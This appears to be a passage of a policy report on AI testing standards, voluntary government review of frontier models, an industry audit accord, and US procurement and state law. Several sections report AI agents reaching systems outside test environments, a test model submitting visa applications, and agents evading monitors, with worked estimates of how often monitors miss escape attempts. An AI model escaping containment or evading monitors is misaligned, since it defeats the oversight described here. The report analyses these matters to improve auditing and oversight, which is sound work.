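The best argument for industry's role is that companies have the models, the data and the people who know how the models fail. A committee without them might require 1,000 runs of every test, not realising that this would cost a small vendor more than it earns from the product. If the standard were voluntary, vendors would then ignore it, and buyers would not get even the records that a less demanding standard would have provided. The Commission adds that companies are the main users of these standards, and that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee would exclude AI providers altogether.

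The best argument against industry input is that developers should not choose the tests for their own products. Suppose several developers have models that do well on exam questions but badly when customers phrase the same questions carelessly. Without conspiring, each developer can truthfully tell the committee that exam questions are cheap, familiar and easy to score, and the committee may then choose a test that misses the models' main fault.

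Participating in JTC 21 also costs far more than emailing a comment to NIST. Experts typically pay for their own travel, and national standards bodies charge membership fees. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One expert from a non-profit told the Observatory that getting access to the documents had taken nine months. Companies that already have an internal policy can offer it as a first draft, and everyone else then has to argue for changes.

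Expertise is also a weaker qualification for deciding questions of value. An engineer can measure the gap between how often a recruitment tool wrongly rejects women and how often it wrongly rejects men, but that measurement does not establish how large a gap is acceptable. *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, describes a dilemma that some commentators see for standards bodies. These bodies can settle such questions themselves, arguably without the legitimacy to do so, or seek a consensus among people with conflicting interests, which may be impossible.

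A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI in an organisation, shows both the extent and the limits of industry's influence. According to an expert on both committees, large US technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for that work. But 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company selling recruitment software could count losing a client as a risk under 42001, whereas the risks under the AI Act would include unfairly rejecting an applicant.

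The companies did not get what they asked for. JTC 21 agreed to review the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission ruled 42001 unsuitable for this part of the Act. The Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

The companies had an advantage because they had helped write the existing text, but their opponents could compare that text with a law. NIST's TEVV draft has no such law behind it, so if a developer argued at SC 42 for deleting a requirement to disclose test questions, nobody could reply that a statute required the disclosure. Industry's influence is therefore probably harder to resist in a purely voluntary standard, although a bad voluntary standard also does less harm.

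Developers may also set up their own standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, September 2026) reported plans for one modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Without similar supervision, an AI version would give developers more control over the tests than they have at NIST or JTC 21.

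### What could make participation fairer

The EU helps small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions take part in standards work by funding four organisations to represent them. Together the organisations receive about €4.2 million a year on average, for work on all subjects, not only AI. The Commission says this covers most of their costs. Small Business Standards, one of the four, now leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation has experts in every working group.

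The four organisations still cannot vote, and they have no automatic right to take part at ISO and IEC, where a text like NIST's would go. A US civil-rights group would need funding to join INCITS/AI, the American committee. The 18 organisations that signed the letter on AI 800-2 could share one specialist there, who would probably achieve more than 18 people attending occasionally.

The Observatory wants JTC 21 to publish its members' affiliations, its consultants' clients, and its minutes and working documents. It quotes the committee's code of conduct as forbidding members to reveal who else took part. The full rule, which the Commission quotes, applies only when members use information from outside the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. The public still cannot see who is on the committee, and the Commission said that even the internal platform shows only which national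 body appointed each expert.

The Commission argues that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that standards bodies fund their work partly by charging for access to standards. This is a reason to keep a nearly finished draft behind a paywall, but it hardly justifies withholding a list of members' employers, because that list is no substitute for the standard.

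The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. In April 2026, the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the EU's Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest requires disclosure of minutes and lists of participants. In her final decision that November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them, but she encouraged it to press standards bodies for more transparency.

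Yeung and Shaw propose a bigger change, in which the Commission would preside over the writing of technical rules, known as common specifications, for politically contested subjects. A public institution would then make the value judgements, but it would still need companies' technical knowledge, and companies could lobby it instead.

Speeding up standard-setting could undermine efforts to make it fairer. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four and widen participation for smaller firms. A shorter process costs less to follow, but tight deadlines favour companies with full-time standards staff, who can answer a 100-page draft in a week.

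People outside the committees can at least comment on late drafts. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), anyone with a stake in a standard can comment during the public enquiry if their country belongs to CEN and CENELEC. JTC 21 then has a set period to resolve the comments, which it has decided to limit strictly.

As with the consortium's suggestions, NIST could publish a table of the main requests from public comments, with a short reason for each decision. This would require no new powers and little money. NIST could group similar comments, so the eight requests that the Chamber and TechNet share would each need only one row. It might explain that it declined to add the appendix the Forum requested because separate guidelines already cover the subject. Readers could not be sure that this was the only reason, but the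 Forum and anyone who disagreed with it would know what to argue when the text reached INCITS/AI.

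## Voluntary testing and audit commitments to the US government

Commenting on a NIST draft doesn't commit a company to anything, but some companies have also made promises to the US government about their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let federal staff test models before release, and six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors to check their safety controls. The government describes these commitments as voluntary, though how voluntary they are depends on what happens to a company that refuses. Developers got some indication of that in June 2026.

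### Early access for government testers

In August 2024, NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give its centre for advanced AI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after their public release. Early access lets the centre's staff test whether a model helps people break into networks, and tell the developer in time to add safeguards before release.

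The developer gets free testing from people who understand national security threats, and the centre gets to study models before their public release. If the centre's staff found a serious danger the week before a launch, they could warn the developer but would have no power to stop the launch.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave security agencies a role in testing AI models. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers.

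A participating developer first asks whether its unreleased model is covered, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. If it is, the government can have access for up to 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that this period runs until the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", who use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. People often describe it instead as 30 days before release. A developer that handed over a model on 1 September might give it to power companies on 1 October and to the public later.

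A May draft of the order would have allowed 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is long enough to run a benchmark many times but too short for a realistic uplift study. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold.

As with any private test, outsiders can't check the classified benchmark's answer key for mistakes, and a mistake could delay a harmless model or clear a dangerous one.

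A White House official said the agencies finished the framework by their deadline in early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The administration did not publish it. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups asked the president to release the framework and develop it openly (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, ARI, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

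The government could publish the programme's rules, including how long a review takes, who decides and what a developer can do about a decision it disagrees with, without helping anyone to cheat or hack. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they don't apply to these rules. Currently, a bank that wants to use a new model can't find out what the government's review would have covered.

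### Two releases that the government held back

The government restricted models from two developers before the framework existed. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the government forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market, as Lee (2026) recounts in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what Americans may sell or send abroad. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, one of the two models.

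A ban on foreign users can make a model unavailable to everyone. A company that sells access over the internet may know a customer's credit card number and email address but not their citizenship, so the quickest way to comply is to switch the model off. Anthropic's models came back on 1 July, after 19 days, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

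On 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic's case, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. The risk analysis company RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", but called it the best way to work with the administration towards wider access.

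Anthropic faced a restriction under export law, whereas OpenAI agreed to a request. But OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a model the government was worried about, so it had little reason to assume that a refusal would end the matter.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The government denies that it licenses AI models. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president has also said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

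Many observers, on both the left and the right, nevertheless call the result a licensing system in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, calls the August framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June. Its author had predicted this outcome when the president signed the order, so he or she may have been quick to see it confirmed.

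The legal journal Just Security explains that a president can't require permits for AI models by executive order alone. The administration would need an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. Courts would quickly block a permit scheme without one.

But the administration didn't need the order to make Anthropic withdraw its models, because it had export controls. A developer deciding whether to join a voluntary review has to consider every power the government could use against it, including those not in the order. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) already suggests that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access.

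Another explanation for what happened in June is that the government was pursuing a quarrel with Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the suspicion that officials were not seriously frightened by the model and were punishing the company for insisting on limits to the military use of Claude. Lee was unsure whether Anthropic was a special case until the news about GPT-5.6 settled the question for Lee. That news suggests a wider policy, although the government could have had different motives in the two cases.

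The term "licensing" describes the pressure on developers fairly well, but not the procedure. Under an ordinary licensing law, an applicant can read the criteria, apply, get a decision and usually appeal. Developers had none of these protections in June, when they faced the possibility of losing the right to sell a model. Transformer's piece makes a similar complaint, calling the system arbitrary and after the fact. It also notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though not in this way.

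The order is legally voluntary, but a developer with a very capable model would have been unwise to treat it as optional that summer. Two cases in one month are not much evidence of how the government will behave in future, and the secrecy of the framework makes it hard to gather more. Outsiders also cannot tell whether developers now take part because the review is quick and useful or because they are afraid not to.

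### The four layers of the White House Accord

The second set of promises covers how companies supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists their companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The White House's later statements name SpaceX instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not on the list.

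The Accord starts from the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then sets out four layers of controls and audits. A hypothetical developer training an agent to find software flaws helps show how they work.

**Internal controls** come first, and require the developer to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. Under the Accord, which mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Our developer might block the agent's internet access and run a program that raises an alarm when the agent tries to get around the block.

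*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the wording about hacking to earlier incidents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment.

An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. It might find that an engineer switched off an alarm during a busy week and forgot to turn it back on. This only works if the team can tell senior people things they don't want to hear, such as that a launch should wait.

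**An outside auditor or evaluator** independently assesses whether the controls work. The Accord allows either, so a company could hire an accounting firm with long experience checking records or a specialist group that knows how to make an agent misbehave.

**An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the internal team, the outside auditor and the people running the controls. It has to make sure the company fixes the faults they find. The auditor can report a bad result to the committee even if the chief executive would prefer to ignore it.

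Companies already supervise their accounts in much the same way, with financial controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. Together they can catch mistakes that any one group would miss. But the later layers depend on the controls the company chose at the start. If our developer never considered that its agent might persuade an employee to open a connection, the internal team, the auditor and the board could all do their jobs well and still miss that risk.

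The Accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the Accord. The president named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies that mislead consumers and would be an obvious choice to handle broken commitments.

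Trump argued for self-policing on the grounds that models are so complex that outsiders struggle to examine them. That difficulty is real, but it also counts against the Accord, which relies on an outside auditor to examine them. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race dynamics that lead developers to make unsafe decisions. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord only a start.

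### The deadlines and the missing author

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. The White House then published the deadlines, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company committed to | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
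| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor has to finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How soon the controls have to work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place for the controls | Who writes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Whether anyone else will learn what the committee finds |

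Each company is due to hire its auditor up to a month before it has standards for the auditor to use. An auditor who starts early might help write those standards and then judge the company against them. The company could avoid this by hiring different people to write the standards and to do the audit.

The timetable also gives the board little evidence to review. A committee that met on 31 January could have a report based on four weeks of auditing, or no report. Its first review would rely mainly on what the company's own staff told it. The companies have promised only to "aim" for this meeting, so missing it would not clearly break the commitment.

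In the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies commit to "minimum internal standards". The statement names no outside author for these standards, and the word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. If so, there could be six different minimums. In the Accord, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they might produce a common text, but the statement does not say they will have one by January.

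The government may also have some influence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, are to lead a working group on the Accord. The task force formally began work on 15 October and gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. The 120 days end on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the companies' standards are due. By then each company may already have trained staff and signed contracts based on its own standards, which would give it a reason to resist changes.

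The six companies could start from the guidance on agent incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, which covers listed connections, monitoring and ways to stop an agent quickly. Each company could adopt those practices as its minimum and explain any it left out. Outsiders could then compare the companies without seeing their confidential systems.

### What an auditor would test against

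Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended". In NIST's terms, this is closer to verification than to validation. The auditor compares the control with what the company meant it to do, and a control can work as intended and still be inadequate.

Suppose the invented developer runs its agent a million times a month in tests, and the agent tries to reach an outside network in one of every 10,000 runs, or 100 times a month. As a control, staff read the records of a randomly chosen 1% of runs. On average they will see one of the 100 attempts, and there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that they will see none. If staff read all 10,000 selected records, the auditor can truthfully report that the control operated as intended, even if they saw no attempts.

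A more useful audit would measure how much the control catches. The auditor could plant 200 harmless imitation escape attempts among the runs and count how many an automated monitor flags. If it flagged 184, its detection rate would be 92%. The developer would pass if the minimum standard were 90% and fail if it were 95%, so whoever writes the standard largely decides the result of the audit.

The planted attempts would also have to resemble real ones. An agent trying to avoid notice might behave more subtly than the auditor's imitations, and the real detection rate would then be lower than 92%. Auditors need people who know how such agents behave, and access to the developer's monitoring system, its records and perhaps the model itself.

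Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with published accounting rules, so two competent firms should usually agree on whether a sale belongs in this year's figures or next year's. No comparable rules exist for how good a monitor for AI agents must be. NIST's planned TEVV standard will not provide them, since NIST deliberately kept it general.

### Who sees the report

Under the Accord, the auditor reports its findings to the board committee. The four layers include no promise to publish those findings or give them to the government. Directors can act on bad news, but they also have a duty to look after the company, so a report that would delay a profitable model puts them in a difficult position.

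The government does plan to get some information directly. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's leaders, is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", although they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting.

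Incident reports cannot replace audit reports, because a company can report only the incidents it notices. The developer in the example above would often notice none of its agent's 100 attempts. An audit is supposed to show how much the company is missing.

Companies have legal reasons to keep audits private. OpenAI already faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A published report that a monitor missed 8% of escape attempts would help a claimant's lawyer if one of those attempts later did harm. The risk of such a lawsuit also gives a company a strong reason to fix the monitor.

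Some details of a defence system should stay secret because they would show an attacker, or a model trained on the report, how to avoid it. But a company could safely publish the auditor's name, the standard used, how much time and access the auditor had, and how many serious faults remained unrepaired. It could also let the auditor list the evidence the auditor was not free to discuss, as METR did after assessing Anthropic. These details would at least prevent a company from presenting a two-week document review as a full examination of its models.

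### Who would approve and pay the auditors

Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. The Accord requires the auditor to be independent, but its description of the auditor's job does not specify who decides whether a firm is independent or competent. It also leaves the company to choose its auditor and, presumably, to pay for the audit.

Companies pay for their own financial audits too, and this arrangement has sometimes failed. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress then limited the other services that auditors may sell to the listed companies they audit, and created a board to register and inspect these auditors, but there is no such board for AI auditors.

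The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse would address both problems by accrediting evaluators and helping to fund them independently. It could check, for example, that an evaluator had staff who understood AI agents and did not earn most of its income from one developer. If it also assigned evaluators to companies, a developer could not choose a lenient one.

Such a body would take time to build and would need funding. Fees from developers would weaken the link between a particular result and a particular payment, but the developers could still jointly threaten to stop paying. Public money would avoid that, though a future government could cut it. Accreditation rules could also favour large firms with compliance departments over the small groups that know most about testing advanced models.

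Commercial testing and certification firms offer a quicker route. They already employ auditors, know how to examine a company's records and could start before 31 December. They tend to favour certificates and audits based on international standards. SGS, for instance, promotes the ISO/IEC 42119 series on AI testing. Buyers can look up an ISO standard, but not a company's internal minimum.

These firms profit when governments or customers expect an audit. They also have reason to prefer an audit that many clients can pass, because a firm that fails most of its clients will lose business. Their usual product may also be unsuitable, since a management certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001 would not show whether a company's agent can escape from a test.

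Companies could use both the clearinghouse and the commercial firms. An audit firm could check that alarms were switched on and that staff repaired the faults they found, while a specialist evaluator tried to get past the controls. The clearinghouse could accredit both. ISO/IEC 42007, still a draft, is meant to help people set up such schemes. For the first audits under the Accord, however, companies will have to choose auditors without the clearinghouse or a finished 42007, so they should publish why they chose them and disclose any other business they do with them.

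In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all signatories of the Accord, were reportedly planning a body of their own, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could replace six sets of minimum standards with one, and approve auditors. Its staff would also be close enough to the developers to know which tests were worth running.

The plan is modeled on FINRA, the US brokers' regulator, but FINRA has legal backing. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it by law, and it can fine members or ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. An AI authority without a law behind it would have none of this support. If it failed a member's new AI model, the member could resign and release the model anyway.

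The Accord's signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to write their commitments into law. Until Congress does, customers, investors and courts may put the most pressure on companies to keep those commitments. To do that, they would need to know what the auditors found.

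## How US law and procurement make guidance binding

Customers can require an AI company to follow a testing practice by writing it into a contract, and federal agencies are among the customers with the most money to spend. Regulators, state legislatures and courts can make guidance legally binding in other ways.

Suppose a federal benefits agency wants an AI assistant to summarise people's claims for its staff. A vendor tests its product on 300 old claims and advertises it as "92% accurate". NIST's draft guideline on benchmarks, AI 800-2, advises evaluators to report the uncertainty too, here a margin of about 3 percentage points, but the vendor would rather leave it out.

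### The federal preference for consensus standards

Under section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, federal agencies "shall use" technical standards from voluntary consensus standards bodies to carry out their policies. An agency can use a different standard if compliance would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical", but its head must send an explanation to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Act places this duty on agencies, so a vendor does not violate it by ignoring a consensus standard.

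OMB's *Circular No. A-119, Revised* (2016) applies the act to regulation, purchasing and other agency programmes. It defines a voluntary consensus standards body by five attributes: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus. Balance means that a broad range of parties takes part and no single interest dominates. Consensus means general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity.

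NIST's guidelines don't qualify, because NIST alone decides on the text. Neither do the Frontier Model Forum's reports, because only developers can join the Forum. A TEVV standard from SC 42, the international AI subcommittee, would probably qualify. Until a suitable standard exists, the circular allows an agency to use other standards or write its own, so the benefits agency can use AI 800-2 today.

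If SC 42 publishes a TEVV standard, the agency will still have plenty of room to depart from it. OMB's circular counts a standard as impractical if it would not meet the agency's needs or would be less useful than another standard. A general standard that prescribes no tests might well be less useful for choosing an assistant than a shared set of 300 claims. The circular also lets agencies decide how much risk is acceptable.

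NIST reports departures from the rule to OMB. Its *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025) is part of a series, begun in 1997, that records when agencies used government-unique standards instead of consensus ones. The paperwork mildly discourages agencies from using their own tests.

The circular also favours performance standards, which state the required result without prescribing how to achieve it. The benefits agency might require that at least 90% of summaries be correct and let vendors choose their methods. But a performance standard is hard to apply without knowing the test score's margin of error. A score of 92% with a margin of 3 points is consistent with a true accuracy of 89%, so the vendor has not yet shown that it meets the requirement.

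### How a regulation takes in a whole document

Regulators often use incorporation by reference, which makes an outside document part of a regulation without reprinting it. If the Director of the Federal Register approves, the law treats the document as published in the Register, although readers have to find it elsewhere.

According to eCFR's *What is the proper language of incorporation?* (1982), a regulation that incorporates another document must use the exact words "incorporated by reference" and identify the document by title, date, edition, author, publisher and number. It must also tell readers where to get a copy and that the document is a requirement. A sentence encouraging companies to "consider" NIST's framework would not be enough to incorporate it.

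Much of NIST's guidance consists of recommendations. If a regulator incorporated a text that says evaluators "should" report uncertainty, companies could argue that they only had to consider doing so. The regulator could avoid this by writing in its own rule that companies "must" report uncertainty and using NIST's document only for the method of calculating it.

Incorporation covers only the approved edition of a standard, not future revisions, according to the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 1. General Provisions § 1.51.1 Policy*. This prevents a standards committee from changing companies' legal duties without a government decision, but it also means a regulation can require an outdated test long after the committee has replaced it. OMB tells agencies to review incorporated standards every three to five years, which is a long interval for AI, or sooner for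 urgent or other compelling reasons.

Companies may also have to pay to read what the law requires of them, because standards bodies such as ISO charge for their texts. Publishers keep their copyright, but OMB asks agencies to consider whether people can afford a standard and to work with its publisher on access, perhaps through a free read-only copy during the comment period.

### What federal buyers can require

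Most of these formalities do not apply to a contract. The benefits agency can copy a sentence from AI 800-2 into its statement of work before NIST finishes the guideline, as long as the contract specifies which draft the sentence comes from.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has written a standard clause for large language models. GSA published a draft in June 2026 and received more than 75 comments over the summer. It then issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that agencies can apply before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, but *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use it earlier.

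The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model handles government data. It doesn't cover a contractor that uses a chatbot only for its own internal work. The main duties that bear on testing are these:

- The contractor must make reasonable efforts to build a model that answers factual questions accurately and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
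- It must tell the government within seven days of a material change that makes the model significantly more biased, less safe, less truthful or worse at its job.
- The government may run its own automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses.
- The government may stop using the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

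The duty to acknowledge uncertainty applies to the model's answers, not its benchmark scores. The benefits agency's assistant should flag when a claimant's file contains two different dates of birth, but the vendor can still advertise a benchmark score of 92% without a margin of error.

The seven-day notice gives the vendor a better reason to calculate a margin of error. Suppose that after an update, the assistant summarises 90% of a new set of 300 claims correctly. The margin on the difference between the two scores is about 4.6 points, so a fall of 2 points could easily be chance. A vendor that ignores margins will either send alarming notices about chance variation or get used to dismissing small falls, one of which may be real. To narrow the margin, it could test on more claims or run both versions on the same ones.

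The law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that a contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours. Contractors must also pass most of the clause on to subcontractors whose work involves government data. NIST has little influence on the clause. Wiley Rein mentions one NIST document, a catalogue of security controls, which helps define open-source components. GSA has therefore reserved a broad right to test without binding itself to NIST's advice on how to test well, and a vendor whose model fails might reasonably ask how many questions the government used.

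A Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 gives acquisition staff templates for carrying out President Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" and an OMB memo on the same subject. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, though staff can adapt the templates to the purchase and its risks. One template helps the buyer choose which information to request, another lists the documents for bidders to submit, and a third supplies contract language.

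This route turned a political principle into contract language in about fifteen months, far faster than a standards committee works, but it does not settle how to measure the principle. The order requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and two evaluators could write very different tests of neutrality. GSA had faced objections to similar wording, and Will found that it mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles" from its clause. The Pentagon's templates keep the term, so a company that sells the same model to both may have to document it in two ways.

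The Pentagon also recognises in its guidance that a reseller knows less about a model than its developer does. If the benefits agency's vendor rents its model from another firm, the agency may get a thorough report on the 300 claims but almost nothing about the training data.

### Evaluation for USAi and gaps in defence purchasing

Some evaluation could happen before an agency writes a contract. In 2026 NIST announced a memorandum of understanding under which its centre for advanced AI helps GSA evaluate models at the procurement stage for USAi, GSA's platform for giving federal staff access to AI models. An agreement between two agencies places no duty on vendors, but if GSA required a certain result for a model to appear on the platform, the centre's methods would affect sales without becoming a regulation.

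Even where good testing guidance exists, buyers may not find it when they need it. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took two hypothetical programmes, one for AI and one for conventional software, through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. For each document or decision the phase requires, Lugo and Davis checked whether official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support.

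The pathway worked well for modular development and general cybersecurity. It gave weak or no direction on governing training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain it, and managing drift, the decline in performance as conditions change. The Pentagon published guidance on testing AI in 2024, but as a supplement to the core instructions. A programme office must write a test strategy, and staff who had not read the supplement could write one that would suit payroll software but be inadequate for a model that changes every month.

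Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the existing pathway and improving the documents that staff already have to complete. That seems sensible, since people under a deadline fill in the forms they are given. However, the study was a paper exercise. It shows where the instructions lack detail, but experienced staff may fill the gaps themselves, and only the records of real programmes could show how often they do.

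### State defences and disclosure duties

State legislatures have instead rewarded companies that follow NIST's work. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The state attorney general enforces it and must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation the company cannot fix.

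A company has a defence in Texas if it discovers its own violation through red teaming or one of several other methods. An internal review also qualifies if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework. Texas doesn't require companies to follow the profile, but a company that does, and keeps records to prove it, is in a better position if the attorney general investigates.

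The Texas legislature referred to the latest version of the NIST profile, which the federal rules for incorporation by reference do not allow. If NIST revises the profile, the conditions of the defence change without a vote by the legislature. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main framework, so a change for political reasons is a real possibility.

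Colorado passed an act in 2024 that went further, but it never took effect. It would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A company that found and fixed a violation would have had a defence if it also followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, so companies that had built compliance programmes around the NIST defence never got to use it. The new law, due to start on 1 January 2027, mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and give them a chance of human review.

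California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

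The California law can make a company's own promise enforceable, though it does not prescribe a test. For example, a large developer might write in its framework that it will report every biology result with a confidence interval, as NIST advises. If it then published a score without one, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to follow the framework. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because a developer that promises less is less exposed to penalties.

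New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to be more like California's law. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. The order can't override a state statute without an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit, but it makes defences and duties under state law less certain for companies planning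 several years ahead.

### Guidance as evidence of reasonable care

Courts can give weight to guidance that no legislature has mentioned. In a negligence case, the injured party has to show that the defendant's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. A judge or jury can look at published guidance to learn which dangers people in the field knew about and which precautions were practical.

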